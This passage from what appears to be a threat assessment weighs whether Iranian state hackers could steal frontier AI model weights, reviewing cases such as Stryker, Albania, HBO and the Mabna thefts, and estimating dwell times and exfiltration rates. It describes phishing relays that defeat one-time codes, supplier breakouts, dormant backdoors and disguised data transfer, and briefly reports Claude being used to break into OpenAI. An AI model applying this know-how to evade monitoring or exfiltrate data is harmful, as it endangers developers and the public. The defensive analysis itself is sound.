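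Most of this access was to email accounts, and the leaks exposed the theft within weeks. The case is good evidence that Iranian hackers can deceive well-briefed people who expect foreign spies to target them. It doesn't show whether they could move from a person's email to a system that requires a hardware key.

Handala has published stolen files more often and more threateningly. In March 2026, besides attacking Stryker, it released personal emails belonging to the FBI director, Kash Patel. According to the Justice Department, it also claimed that month to have taken 851 GB of data from members of a Hasidic Jewish community. The group posted the names and sensitive details of about 190 people it linked to the Israeli military or government, and told them it was watching them.

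Handala's latest known operation went through a supplier. On 16 November 2026 the group emailed Reuters to say it had sent bomb threats to prisons across the United States. It then handed over roughly 130 GB of data as proof, Vicens (2026) reports in *Exclusive-Iran-linked hackers steal US inmate data, send bomb threats to jails*. The sample held nearly 1,300 recordings of inmates' calls, nearly 1,000 transcripts of their text conversations, hundreds of photographs and a sheriff's list of 1,644 active warrants. Officials at jails in Texas, Iowa and Oklahoma confirmed that the threat had appeared on the tablets they give inmates for calling their families.

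Jail officials in Iowa and Oklahoma said that Prodigy Solutions, a New Jersey company that provides technology to jails, told them of a cybersecurity incident on the same day. Prodigy would neither confirm nor deny a breach. Handala also named Tech Friends, which said that it had not been targeted and that Prodigy ran Tech Friends' software on Prodigy's own servers. Tech Friends had recently helped restore the software from backups after several of those servers went offline, so the hackers may have damaged systems as well as copying data.

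Reuters checked some of the names and conversations and found them genuine, but could not determine how much Handala had taken in total. The sample is the largest amount of data from any of these cases that an outsider has actually held, about a fifteenth the size of a 2 TB model. Nobody knows how long the copying took or whether anyone at the supplier was monitoring outgoing traffic. Some of the messages dated from mid-November, so the hackers had very recent access. The group said it wanted to show that American security is "pure illusion".

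### Water and energy controllers

CyberAv3ngers, the IRGC persona, attacks programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other industrial machinery. Some operators leave these controllers reachable from the open internet. The group broke into US water systems in 2023. *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Unit 42 has since tracked a more methodical campaign against water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain, which ran from February 2025 to August 2026.

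The group previously concentrated on one manufacturer's devices and now attacks several. It connects through the same protocols that engineers use, which makes its traffic harder to tell from theirs. These attacks require knowledge of industrial equipment, but the group does not have to work its way through a defended network, because the controllers are directly on the internet.

The evidence for Iran's involvement varies a good deal between incidents. The FBI, the National Security Agency and five other US bodies have jointly attributed a campaign against American equipment to hackers affiliated with Iran. The attribution for the British targets rests more on Unit 42's own analysis.

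In late July 2026 someone attacked more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. ABC News' *Investigators looking into possible Iran connection in Minnesota water system hacks* (2026) quoted officials who were examining an Iranian connection, and a CBS News report from the same week called the connection unconfirmed. The security firm LevelBlue (2026) therefore treats the wave that began on 27 July as separate from the campaign that the agencies attributed to Iran, though closely related to it.

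The October 2026 attacks on refrigeration controllers in hundreds of French supermarkets, which aimed to spoil food, fall somewhere in between. The Hacker News links them to the same group. DomainTools found Iranian-language commentary that presented them as a warning to Europe to stay out of military action against Iran. The commentary shows that someone used the attacks to send a message, which is weaker evidence of responsibility than shared tools or servers.

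### The cases against the five requirements

The table compares each case with the first four requirements. None of them provides evidence about the fifth, use, because running a stolen model takes equipment and skills that wiper attacks and leaks don't require.

| Case | Entry | Reach | Concealment | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aramco, 2012 | Phishing email to an IT employee | About 30,000 office computers; isolated production network unharmed | Two months or so | No large theft shown |
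| Sands, 2014 | Weak test server at one casino | From Pennsylvania to the Las Vegas headquarters | Nine days after getting in | Some personal data |
| Albania, 2021–22 | Flaw public since 2019 | Many government networks, later the border system | About 14 months | Email and police data, amount not public |
| Trump campaign, 2024 | Phishing from a trusted account | Mailboxes | Weeks | Up to 100 GB, claimed |
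| Stryker, 2026 | Not established | Highest rights in the company's Microsoft systems | Hid commands; length of stay not public | 50 TB claimed; the company found no sign of it |
| Jail supplier, 2026 | Apparently through the supplier | Records and tablets at several jails | Not public | About 130 GB seen, total unknown |
| Water and energy, 2025–26 | Devices open to the internet | Little needed | Used engineers' normal protocols | None reported |

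Iranian hackers' record is strongest at gaining entry, though most of their victims made it easy. They have got in through deception, guessed passwords, old software flaws and suppliers. As far as the public evidence shows, none of these cases required a previously unknown software flaw, and none of the victims is known to have had defences like those of a frontier developer.

The record on reach is more mixed. The Sands and Stryker hackers had the considerable skill needed to take control of a large corporate network. But the table includes no case in which hackers got from such a network into a system that the owner had deliberately separated from it. Albania comes closest, since the border system was sensitive, but there is no public account of how well the police had separated it from the rest of government.

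It is hard to judge from these attacks how well the hackers can hide, because they intended their victims to find out. Hackers who plan to wipe 30,000 computers on a certain morning need to stay hidden only until then, while a thief copying model weights has to stay hidden until the last piece is out.

The table's evidence is weakest on data transfer. The two largest figures for a single victim, 851 GB and 50 TB, are Handala's own claims. The 130 GB that Reuters received is solid, but it came from a small supplier whose traffic controls nobody has described.

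### Why Iran chooses to be noticed

Most of these attacks were retaliation, which has to be visible to deter anyone. Adelson had talked of a nuclear strike on Iran. Albania shelters the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exiled opposition group that has called for the overthrow of the Iranian government. Middle East Institute's *Iran's Balkan Front* cites investigators at the security firm Mandiant who saw the 2022 attack as punishment for sheltering the group. Handala called the Stryker attack revenge for a strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and for cyberattacks on Iran's allies.

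Destructive attacks also require few resources, and the Sands wiper was tiny. Check Point Research's *Handala Hack* (2026) describes the group entering commands by hand, using publicly available tools and sometimes buying access from criminals. Its members sometimes delete a victim's files manually. CSIS argues that Iran values such operations for their symbolism, because it wants to frighten foreign publics and look more powerful than it is. CSIS also warns against mistaking the attention these attacks attract for impact, because even the Stryker attack caused only short-term disruption and did not change the course of the war.

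The personas are meant to provide deniability. Switching between them lets the ministry vary its message and obscure who is responsible, according to DomainTools' *Handala* (2026). Governments have still attributed attacks to Iran quickly. The Justice Department seized Handala's websites and named the ministry eight days after the Stryker attack, and Albania publicly blamed Iran within two months of being attacked. Iran can still publicly deny an attack, which may make it easier for a victim's government to avoid a military response.

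These motives would fit stealing a model to publish it, though they give Iran little reason to steal one for secret use. A group that copied the weights of an American company's best model and posted them online would embarrass the company, and anyone could then run the model without its safeguards. The group would not need its own chips, so the fifth requirement would not apply, but it would still have to reach the file and move all of it out undetected.

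Claiming such a theft would be far easier than carrying one out. Handala exaggerates, and it could claim to have stolen a model and offer internal emails as proof. A false claim of this kind is likely to reach the public well before a true one, and a developer would find it hard to disprove quickly.

### The wiper as the end of a quiet intrusion

Wiping a network ends the attacker's access to it, so a spy service might do it only when it has finished collecting or when a war makes the damage worth more than the information. On this less comforting reading of the same cases, a wiper attack is the last stage of a long operation, and outsiders who judge Iran by its wiper attacks overlook the spying that came before.

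Albania fits this well, and so does a recent intrusion attributed to Handala. Check Point Research found that someone seems to have had access for several months before the destruction. In the final hours before it, the hackers mainly checked that their stolen administrator logins still worked. CSIS expected Iran to turn existing access into wiping attacks during the war, and noted evidence that MOIS hackers were already inside the networks of American and Israeli companies. If this is the usual pattern, the public learns only of the intrusions that Iran chose to end with a destructive attack.

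Erasing computers can also hide a theft, because it destroys some of the records that would show what the hackers had copied. This is one more reason to treat Stryker's early statement with care.

But the pattern does not hold everywhere. The Sands hackers had nine days, and the attacks on water controllers hardly involved an intrusion in the usual sense. Check Point Research judges that, overall, Handala looks for quick, opportunistic wins. It was unsure whether the months of earlier access were Handala's own work, because the methods differed slightly from the group's usual ones. Another team may have got in quietly and passed the access on, as Microsoft concluded had happened in Albania. If so, the patient work was done by Iran's espionage groups, and Handala's crudeness is little evidence of how capable those groups are.

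The hackers' quiet reading of email in Albania should therefore raise estimates of how long Iranian teams can stay inside a poorly monitored network. It is much weaker evidence that they could transfer a model's weights out. Stolen email is useful one message at a time, so the hackers could copy some whenever it seemed safe, and they would have kept those copies even if the government had thrown them out after six months. A thief who loses access after copying half of a model's weights can't run the model.

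## Phishing and long, quiet intrusions

Some Iranian hackers never announce their work, and a few seem to have stayed inside a network for years. Security firms disagree about how much this matters. Tenable's *Operation Epic Fury*, a notice on the war that began in February 2026, describes Iranian groups moving over several years from stealthy espionage towards destructive attacks. SentinelOne's *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape*, written some months into the war, argues that the bigger risk is the access Iran builds up quietly, because hackers can use it to spy now and to do damage when their orders change.

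Recent cases support SentinelOne more than Tenable. In early February 2026, before the first strikes, MuddyWater began an operation that reached a US bank, a US airport and the Israeli branch of an American company that supplies software to defence customers. SentinelOne warns against assuming this was preparation for war, since nobody outside Iran knows what the access was originally for. Homeland Justice, the persona behind the destructive attacks in Albania, has moved in the opposite direction to the one Tenable describes. Fokker and Fernández Provecho report that in mid-2025 it took over email systems at Oman's foreign ministry and sent malicious documents to more than 100 officials and diplomats in 30 countries, especially people involved in talks on a Hamas ceasefire.

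### Patient impersonation

APT42 and APT35, the overlapping IRGC groups, usually start an intrusion by striking up a conversation with the target. *Uncharmed* (Rozmann, Koksal and colleagues, 2024), a study by the security firm Mandiant, describes APT42 posing as journalists and event organisers. Its hackers correspond with a target until the target trusts them, then send a conference invitation or a genuine document. They use the logins they obtain to enter the target's cloud accounts. They have mostly gone after campaign groups, media organisations, universities, lawyers and activists.

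KELA calls strategic patience the group's defining trait and says its targets changed with Iran's priorities, from think tanks before 2020 to healthcare and pharmaceutical research during the pandemic, and then to journalists and dissidents. The pharmaceutical targeting suggests that if Tehran wanted AI research, the group would probably send the same friendly emails to AI researchers.

Check Point Research's *Iranian Educated Manticore Targets Leading Tech Academics* (2025) describes a campaign against Israeli journalists, cyber security experts and computer science professors at leading universities. The hackers posed as fictitious assistants to technology executives and researchers, and contacted their targets by email and WhatsApp. Anyone who replied got a link to a fake Gmail login page or a Google Meet invitation. According to Fokker and Fernández Provecho, the campaign ran from January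 to June 2025 and used more than 130 internet domains.

The fake pages could also get past the one-time codes that many services require in addition to a password. The victim types both into the fake page, and the attackers' software enters them on the real site before the code expires. *Iran APT Landscape Report* (2026), from the South Korean threat intelligence firm S2W, describes APT42 using the same method, along with "app passwords", which some services issue for older programs that can't handle a second login step.

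Iranian state hackers are good at manipulating people. Recorded Future (2022) compared them with Russian groups in this respect and attributed their skill to their understanding of foreign societies, languages and politics.

### Guessed passwords and fake job offers

APT33, the IRGC group known for spying on aerospace and energy companies, often uses password spraying, which doesn't require talking to the target. Hackers try a few common passwords on many accounts, so that no account has enough failed attempts to lock. UltraViolet Cyber's *Threat Advisory Special Report* says that groups including APT33 get in at scale through password spraying and phishing, then stay in the victim's cloud services, where their activity looks like normal administration. S2W counts APT33 among ten Iranian groups active between 2024 and March 2026.

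Password spraying suits a hacker who doesn't need a particular account. It is unlikely to work against a developer that requires a hardware key at every login, though it might still work on an account that someone forgot to protect, such as one on a test system or at a supplier.

The group that Mandiant calls UNC1549 puts more effort into each target. Check Point Research calls it Nimbus Manticore, and Fokker and Fernández Provecho call it Tortoiseshell. All three sources link it to Iran, the last two specifically to the IRGC. Since at least June 2022, its hackers have approached staff at aerospace, defence and telecoms companies on LinkedIn and by email with fake job offers. When a victim opens what looks like recruitment material, it installs a backdoor. Fokker and Fernández Provecho count dozens of infected devices and list targets in Denmark, Sweden, Portugal, Israel and the United Arab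 Emirates.

In 2026 the group expanded its targets to include the software industry. Check Point Research's *Fast and Furious* (2026) describes three waves of attacks. In February the hackers sent software and aviation staff a fake job opportunity at the consulting firm Accenture. During the war they impersonated a US airline and hid a new backdoor, MiniFast, behind a working copy of the Zoom installer. In April they created a fake download page for SQL Developer, a tool for working with databases, and got it to rank high in Bing and DuckDuckGo results. The people who search for that tool include the kind of engineers AI companies employ.

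Check Point Research sees signs that the hackers wrote MiniFast with the help of AI, such as repetitive naming and elaborate error handling around trivial steps. Using AI probably helped the group keep producing new tools while Iran was being bombed. SentinelOne sees AI as a way for Iranian hackers to do their existing work faster.

### Getting in through a supplier

UNC1549 also gets into well-defended companies through their suppliers. *Frontline Intelligence* (El-Banna, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes incidents that Mandiant has investigated since mid-2024 at aerospace, aviation and defence companies. Many companies give suppliers a remote desktop meant to show only certain programs. The hackers logged in with passwords stolen from a supplier and broke out of it into the company's network.

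This is better evidence of reach than any of the wiper attacks, because the hackers crossed a barrier the owner had deliberately set up. A remote desktop for contractors is a weaker barrier than the ones around model weights, which require a second person's approval. But AI developers also rely on suppliers, and the contractors who got a key to Anthropic's models in April 2026 found it in a supplier's system.

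Once inside a network, UNC1549 plants backdoors that do almost nothing for months, then uses them to return after the victim thinks it has removed the hackers. Each copy of a tool that the group installed after breaking in was a slightly different file, even within the same network, so a defender who finds one copy can't find the others by searching for identical files.

El-Banna and colleagues also saw the group behave carelessly. To collect more passwords, the hackers sometimes reset the password of a server that checks everyone's logins, which usually caused an outage. Some victims may have mistaken the outage for an ordinary fault, but a developer with round-the-clock security staff would probably investigate.

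### Old flaws and the sale of access

Pioneer Kitten relies less on deceiving people. Companies let staff connect from outside through devices such as VPN gateways, which must be reachable from the internet. The group scans for devices with flaws that their owners have not fixed. CISA's *Iran-based Cyber Actors Enabling Ransomware Attacks on US Organizations* (2024), written with the FBI and a Defense Department centre, lists flaws in equipment from Citrix, F5, Ivanti, Palo Alto Networks and Check Point. In April 2024 the group was already scanning for Palo Alto devices with a flaw made public that month.

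The FBI judges that the group chooses its victims mainly by who has a vulnerable device. Its long list of American schools, banks, hospitals and local governments is therefore weak evidence about whether it could get into a particular company that patches its devices quickly.

Fixing the flaw does not always remove the hackers, who sometimes install a backdoor just after the owner has patched the device. They have also filed requests asking a victim's security staff to exempt their tools from checks, which would be useful against a company that runs only pre-approved software. They are not always discreet, and on one network they created an account named "John McCain".

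Pioneer Kitten has also sold its access. Under the name Br0k3r, it offered criminals full administrative control of networks around the world. Later it worked directly with three ransomware gangs, NoEscape, RansomHouse and ALPHV, in exchange for a share of the ransoms. It did not tell the gangs that it was in Iran. The hackers worried about Iranian officials monitoring their cryptocurrency, so the FBI thinks the government probably did not approve of the ransomware work. Separately, the group steals technical data from organisations in Israel and Azerbaijan, apparently for the state.

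According to the same advisory, the hackers concealed their thefts by sending data stolen from one organisation through the cloud accounts of another that they had hacked earlier. To anyone watching the network, the traffic would seem to be going to a legitimate customer of a well-known cloud company.

### How long they have stayed

The longest case on record may have begun on 21 September 2017, when hackers put a remote-control tool on a computer of the Kurdistan Regional Government in northern Iraq. The Slovak security firm ESET discovered the hackers in 2023, after they used a new backdoor against Kurdish diplomats, and calls them BladedFeline. ESET also found older tools that it associates with APT34, and it concludes with medium confidence that BladedFeline is part of that group. More tools appeared on the Kurdish government's systems after the discovery, from December 2023 to February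 2024.

ESET says the hackers kept their access throughout. But its timeline has gaps of up to 22 months between dated tools, so they might have lost access at some point and regained it. Either way, they kept returning to one target for more than six years.

BladedFeline also got into Iraq's national government and a telecoms company in Uzbekistan. One of its tools, Whisper, receives commands through a hacked mailbox and sends a short email every ten hours to report that it is still running. Fokker and Fernández Provecho describe APT34 using hacked Iraqi government mailboxes in a similar way from late 2024, and stealing passwords through mail servers in the Emirates and elsewhere in the Gulf. Commands hidden in ordinary email are hard to spot, but moving terabytes through a mailbox would attract attention.

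| Victim | Group | Time before discovery | What the hackers took | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurdistan Regional Government | BladedFeline, probably part of APT34 | Over five years, if access was continuous | Access to officials' computers, for spying | ESET noticed a new backdoor and traced older ones |
| Infrastructure operator in the Middle East | Probably Pioneer Kitten | About 18 months, perhaps three and a half years | Selected emails | The victim began removing the hackers in late 2024 |
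| Albanian government | Several Iranian teams, one linked to APT34 | 14 months | Email | The hackers' own ransomware |
| Telecoms company in Uzbekistan | BladedFeline | Perhaps a year | Access, for spying | ESET found it while studying the Kurdish case |
| Unnamed Middle Eastern government | APT34 or MuddyWater | Up to eight months | Files, emails and passwords | Symantec identified it |
| Aerospace and defence companies | UNC1549 | Some backdoors silent for months, totals not public | Logins, source code and screenshots | Mandiant investigated the break-ins |

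Fortinet, a maker of network security equipment, investigated the infrastructure case and saw overlaps with Pioneer Kitten (The Hacker News, 2025). The reported duration of nearly two years, from May 2023 to February 2025, includes time when the victim already knew about the hackers. The victim first acted against them around late November 2024, which gives a dwell time of about 18 months. Fortinet also found signs that the hackers had been there since May 2021.

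When the victim began to remove the intruders, they installed two more backdoors. After the victim shut them out in December, they tried to get back in through flaws in BioTime, a timekeeping product, and by phishing eleven employees. Fortinet concluded that several people had worked on the operation by hand, on a regular schedule, and had made typing mistakes in their commands.

The operator had a restricted network for its industrial equipment, which Fortinet considers a key target. The hackers chained four tools together to get past internal barriers and reached systems next to that network. Fortinet found no evidence that they ever got into it, although they went unnoticed in the organisation for at least 18 months. For model theft, this apparent failure to breach the most protected part of the organisation matters at least as much as what the hackers achieved.

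The hackers stole files from the unnamed Middle Eastern government in 2023. The Record's *Iran-backed hackers dwelled for 8 months in Mideast government’s system, report says* cites Symantec's finding that they reached a first computer on 1 February, a second four days later, a third by April and a fourth on 7 May. By 9 September they had taken over twelve computers, and there were signs of their tools on dozens more. A Symantec analyst called the length of the intrusion "near the upper end of the scale". SecurityWeek's *Iranian Hackers Lurked for 8 Months in Government Network* explains that Symantec's name for the hackers, Crambus, covers both APT34 and MuddyWater, so the case can't be fully attributed to either group.

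Some Iranian tools are built to stay in a network for a long time. Most backdoors regularly contact the hackers' server, and defenders look for that traffic. A passive backdoor waits on the victim's own web server for a request containing a secret marker, so it doesn't initiate contact. ESET found one in the Iraqi case. Fokker and Fernández Provecho describe a collection of them that ShroudedSnooper, another MOIS-linked group, built for use in telecoms and government networks in Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Israel. Building the collection, which includes a component adapted from an Iranian antivirus product, took real engineering skill.

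Iranian groups can also keep trying to break into the same target. Unit 42 counted four waves of phishing by MuddyWater against one energy and marine services company in the Middle East over six months. The hackers tailored each wave to a different department, starting in August 2025 with project engineers, who received a document about subsea pipelines.

Suppose defenders have a 1% chance of noticing an intruder on any given day, as in the earlier worked example. An intruder would then have about a 1.4% chance of lasting 14 months. Iran's hackers break into a great many networks, so at that rate luck alone would produce some stays as long as the one in Albania. No realistic number of attempts would produce a continuous five-year stay at 1% a day, so the Kurdish government's daily chance of noticing must have been much lower. The long stays are therefore good evidence of weak monitoring,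 and somewhat weaker evidence of the hackers' skill.

### Flaws that nobody else knows about

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, so no update exists to fix it and even a careful company is exposed. Iranian groups seem to use them rarely, and none of the operations described here clearly involved one.

Fokker and Fernández Provecho say that Pioneer Kitten and APT34 used zero-days, but the details don't support either claim well. The Hacker News describes the flaws in the industrial timekeeping software that Pioneer Kitten targeted as known, and their catalogue numbers date from 2023, a year or more before the hackers tried them. The only flaw Fokker and Fernández Provecho identify for APT34 is one in Windows that Microsoft fixed in June 2024, and they date the campaign from September. APT34 may have used other flaws that nobody has named.

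China and Russia have a much stronger record of using zero-days than Iran. Chinese hackers used several at once to break into Microsoft Exchange mail servers around the world in early 2021, and Russian military intelligence exploited one in Outlook for about a year before Microsoft fixed it in March 2023.

Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop states that chain such flaws together, and this evidence does not show that Iran is one of them. The gap between Iran and those states may be narrowing, though. A small firm used Claude to break into OpenAI in September 2026, which suggests that finding a way in now takes fewer experts.

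### How far the skill carries over to an AI developer

None of these threat reports describes an Iranian intrusion or attempted intrusion at a frontier AI developer or major cloud provider. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because victims often keep quiet and most of the reports concern governments, defence companies and infrastructure. Rapid7's *Iran’s Cyber Playbook in the Escalating Regional Conflict* (2026) lists cloud providers among the companies that hackers might use to reach others, but gives no example. The closest known targets are the Israeli professors and the software staff who received fake job offers.

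**Staff logins.** The relay trick that APT35 and APT42 use against one-time codes should fail against hardware keys, which Anthropic's staff use and S2W recommends as a defence. APT42 has also approached senior government and defence officials on WhatsApp, then installed a backdoor that ran almost entirely in the computer's memory and stole session cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in. A thief with a fresh cookie may not need to log in, so infecting an employee's computer is more promising than stealing a password. However, Anthropic also requires a company-managed device to access the systems that hold the weights.

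**Software on staff computers.** Anthropic's computers run only pre-approved programs, which should stop most of the fake installers. UNC1549 has tried to get around this kind of control. It signs some of its backdoors with genuine certificates, and El-Banna and colleagues suggest one reason is that companies often approve any software with a valid signature. It also places its files where a legitimate Microsoft program will load them. A developer that approves programs one at a time, and checks what they load, would be much harder to fool than one that trusts signatures.

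Large AI models run on clusters of Linux servers in data centres. Most of the techniques in these reports exploit Microsoft's Windows, its mail servers or the way Windows networks manage accounts, and Fokker and Fernández Provecho say MuddyWater works only against Windows. UNC1549 does have a Linux backdoor, and it runs its control servers on Microsoft's cloud, where their traffic looks like normal business traffic. An Iranian team that got into a developer's office network would be familiar with the systems there, but would have less practice with the Linux servers that hold the weights.

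A defence contractor is a better comparison for an AI developer than a ministry is, and UNC1549's work against contractors is the strongest sign that some Iranian hackers can stay hidden from competent defenders. But a backdoor that lies dormant for months is easy to miss, whereas a thief copying a model has to send data out steadily, and none of these cases shows an Iranian group doing that on a large scale undetected. In the Albanian intrusion, CISA estimates that a likely email theft about eight months in took roughly 3 to 20 GB, which is at most one per cent of a 2 TB model. The hackers also copied email at other times, but no total is public.

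### The intrusions nobody has reported

Victims or investigators found the hackers in every case in the table except Albania, where the hackers revealed themselves by deploying ransomware. The experts RAND interviewed thought most operations by the most capable states never become public. Iran's best operations could therefore be missing from the public record.

SentinelOne, writing about attacks on Iran itself, treats public reporting as a minimum record of what took place. It adds that knowing some incidents go unreported does not justify filling the gap with rumour. A hidden operation at an AI developer is possible, but that possibility alone is not evidence of one.

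The files leaked from APT34 and APT35 give some evidence about Iran's undetected operations. Neither leak revealed a stock of zero-days or a team much more skilled than those already known. Leaks from two groups can't rule out such a team elsewhere, and neither group is UNC1549 or ShroudedSnooper, the two that look most skilled at hiding. But the leaks suggest that Iran's undetected operations are mostly similar to the known ones.

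Published reports also make intruders look more successful than they are, because security firms are more likely to write up a five-year intrusion than one that a customer stopped in an afternoon. Most failed attempts go unpublished, so the record doesn't show how often good defences work.

These cases should raise estimates of Iran's chances, mainly of staying hidden. Based on the wiper attacks alone, one might give an Iranian team a one in twenty chance of going undetected inside a frontier developer for the months a theft would take. UNC1549's record against defence companies would justify perhaps one in ten, though this is a rough judgement, and a lower estimate is reasonable for readers who give more weight to the group's outages. There is less reason to raise estimates of Iran's chances of getting in, and that reason is mainly the possibility of entry through suppliers, since hardware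 keys hinder the phishing that works so well on academics and officials.

An attacker must meet all five requirements, so doubling the chance of staying hidden doubles the chance of the whole theft, but that chance was very low to begin with. A published case of an Iranian group spending months inside a company that uses hardware keys and central monitoring would justify a much larger increase in the estimate.

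## How much data Iranian operators have copied out

US prosecutors accuse the Mabna Institute, a company in Tehran, of stealing 31.5 TB from universities between 2013 and 2017. That is about sixteen times the size of a 2 TB AI model, but the total came from thousands of small thefts. Iranian hackers have also claimed very large thefts from single victims, though they are the only source for the amounts.

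### The Mabna Institute

Gholamreza Rafatnejad and Ehsan Mohammadi founded the company in about 2013 to give Iranian universities and research organisations access to foreign scientific collections. Sanctions had cut Iran off from the subscription databases that academics elsewhere rely on, according to *17 Iranians Indicted for $3.4 Billion Academic Hack Targeting 22 Countries* (2026), a commentary by the Polish law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec. The US charged the founders and seven others in March 2018, according to the Justice Department's *Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*, and eight more people in August 2026, according to its *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026). Five of those eight belong to the group the Treasury Department described the same month, which often works for the MOIS.

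All of this is allegation. None of the 17 is in custody, so a court may never test the figures.

Prosecutors say Mabna ran its university campaign for the IRGC, which paid for part of it. The hackers looked up what a professor had published, then wrote to the professor posing as an academic at another university who had enjoyed a recent article and wanted to share some others. The links led to a copy of the professor's own university login page. The campaign targeted more than 100,000 professors and, according to the Justice Department's 2018 *Sealed Indictment*, compromised the accounts of 7,998, of whom 3,768 worked in the United States. One hacker, Mostafa Sadeghi, took over about 1,000 accounts and trained one of Mabna's founders.

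With those logins, the hackers downloaded journals, theses, dissertations and electronic books from 144 American universities and 178 in other countries. They sent at least 31.5 TB to servers they controlled outside the United States. The theft benefited the IRGC and paying customers. One website, Megapaper, sold stolen material to Iranian universities and other buyers. Another, Gigapaper, let customers use a professor's hijacked account to browse a foreign university's library.

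American universities spent $3.4 billion to buy and access the kind of material Mabna stole, and they still had it after the theft. Many accounts of the case mention this figure, often mistaking it for the value of what was stolen, as Kancelaria Skarbiec does. Defense One's *DOJ charges 17 Iranians in cybertheft campaign* points out that prosecutors did not describe the whole sum as a loss.

The hackers also broke into staff email at 42 American companies and 11 foreign ones, as well as at US government bodies and the United Nations. The 2018 list of American victims included eleven technology companies. The hackers got in by password spraying, copied whole mailboxes and often set the accounts to forward new messages to them. The Justice Department doesn't say how much email they took, but it seems to be in addition to the 31.5 TB.

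Some of the defendants kept hacking after 2018. Becker's Hospital Review's *Feds charge 17 Iranians in hacking scheme that targeted healthcare* reports that the new indictment includes a second campaign, which ran until 2022 and compromised a major airline, three US defence contractors and a public utility. In December 2020 one defendant tried common passwords against the servers of a company developing a COVID-19 vaccine. Victims spent more than $20 million investigating and repairing the damage. These companies resemble an AI developer much more than a university library does, but the Justice Department's announcement gives no figure for the data the hackers took from them and repeats the 2018 total of 31.5 TB.

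### What the 31.5 TB consists of

Dividing the total shows how thinly Mabna spread its work:

31,500 GB ÷ about 1,826 days ≈ 17 GB a day

31,500 GB ÷ 322 universities ≈ 98 GB each

31,500 GB ÷ 7,998 accounts ≈ 4 GB each

If a journal article takes up about 2 MB, 4 GB is some 2,000 articles. That is a lot for one professor to download, but spread over several months it need not stand out among a whole university's downloads. Each university lost an average of about 0.05 GB a day over the five years, and at that rate a 2 TB file would take about a century to copy.

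The five-year average probably understates the speed. The charges cover about three years for one university and two and a half for another. If a typical university lost its 98 GB in two and a half years, the rate would be double, about 0.1 GB a day, and copying 2 TB would still take about fifty years.

The Justice Department's statements don't break the total down by university, so a few may have lost far more than the rest. If one university lost 2 TB, twenty times the average, the hackers would have taken just under 2 GB a day from it over three years. They may also have emptied some accounts in bursts, and the most they ever took from one place in a day is not public. That daily maximum matters most for stealing a model, and even a generous guess at it falls well short of the 10 to 100 GB a day in the earlier worked example.

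The universities do not seem to have been watching for this sort of traffic. Prosecutors say the campaign lasted more than four years, and before announcing the charges the FBI gave foreign police details of the victims so that the police could notify them. This suggests that at least some universities had not noticed the campaign. Universities give thousands of people access to large collections from anywhere in the world, so a professor's account that downloads articles from abroad at night is not very suspicious. Staff at an AI developer have no similar reason to send pieces of a model's weights to a server abroad.

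The Mabna hackers could also have succeeded with far fewer accounts. If universities had shut down half of them before the hackers took anything, Mabna would still have ended up with roughly 15 TB of usable articles, whereas half of a model's weights would be useless. The 31.5 TB is therefore good evidence that Iranian hackers can organise a long campaign, receive tens of terabytes and find a use for them, but poor evidence that they could take 2 TB from one place.

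### HBO

The theft from HBO, the American television company, is a better comparison because the data came from one company. The Justice Department's *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Iranian National* describes how Behzad Mesri, who had previously attacked military systems and nuclear software for the Iranian military, began looking in about May 2017 for places where HBO staff could log in remotely. By July he had taken over several accounts and used them to copy unaired episodes of series including *Barry* and *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, scripts and plot summaries for *Game of Thrones*, financial documents and an employee's email.

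Mesri was not one of the original Mabna defendants, but the 2026 charges include him and treat HBO as one of the institute's targets. They also accuse five other defendants of taking part directly. According to Kancelaria Skarbiec, two of those five were members of Iran's cyber police as well as Mabna contractors.

The usual figure for the HBO theft is 1.5 TB, which comes from an extortion email that the hackers sent the company on 23 July 2017. Prosecutors quote the claim without confirming it, and they list the kinds of file that Mesri took but give no total of their own. The figure is plausible, since video files are large and the hackers did publish unaired episodes. But they were demanding $5.5 million, soon raised to $6 million, so they had a reason to exaggerate.

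They exaggerated in other ways too. They claimed that it took them six months to get into HBO's systems and that they spent $500,000 a year on zero-days, Security Affairs reports. According to prosecutors, Mesri began studying the company only about two months before the ransom demand and got in through employees' accounts.

HBO seems to have learned of the theft from the hackers. On 27 July an HBO executive, John Beyler, wrote to thank them for "making us aware" of security weaknesses and added, "You have the advantage of having surprised us." *Leaked email shows HBO negotiating with hackers* (O'Brien and Arbel, 2017) reports that he offered them $250,000, which he called a bug bounty, the reward companies pay researchers for reporting flaws. A person close to the investigation told O'Brien and Arbel that the email was genuine but was meant to buy time, so Beyler may have been flattering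 the hackers. Still, neither prosecutors nor O'Brien and Arbel mention any alarm at HBO before the hackers' first email.

If the 1.5 TB figure is right and the copying ran from 1 May to 23 July, it averaged about 18 GB a day. Kancelaria Skarbiec puts the start of the intrusion in June, which would raise the average to about 29 GB a day. At those rates, copying 2 TB would take about 70 to 110 days. This case is the strongest evidence that people working for the Iranian state can take a file the size of a model's weights from a single company without anyone noticing.

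The HBO example has two weaknesses besides the uncertain total. A television company regularly sends very large video files to editors, dubbing studios and broadcasters, so 18 GB a day is probably easier to hide there than in most offices. There is also no public account of whether HBO was limiting or even measuring its outgoing traffic in 2017, as Anthropic now does.

### Smaller thefts with better evidence

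The amounts that outsiders have been able to check have usually been small. CISA estimated that one email theft in Albania took between 3 and 20 GB. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *5GB of stolen Cal Water data are now publicly available* that Handala published 5 GB of data in June 2026 from the California Water Service, a utility that serves millions of people. The 130 GB of jail data that Handala gave Reuters is still the largest such sample.

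Reports of spying operations rarely include the amount of data stolen. SentinelOne describes an attempt by MuddyWater, during its early 2026 intrusions, to move stolen data to a commercial cloud storage service, but does not say how much data was involved or whether the attempt succeeded. Using cloud storage would help to hide where a stolen model was going, but not how much data was leaving.

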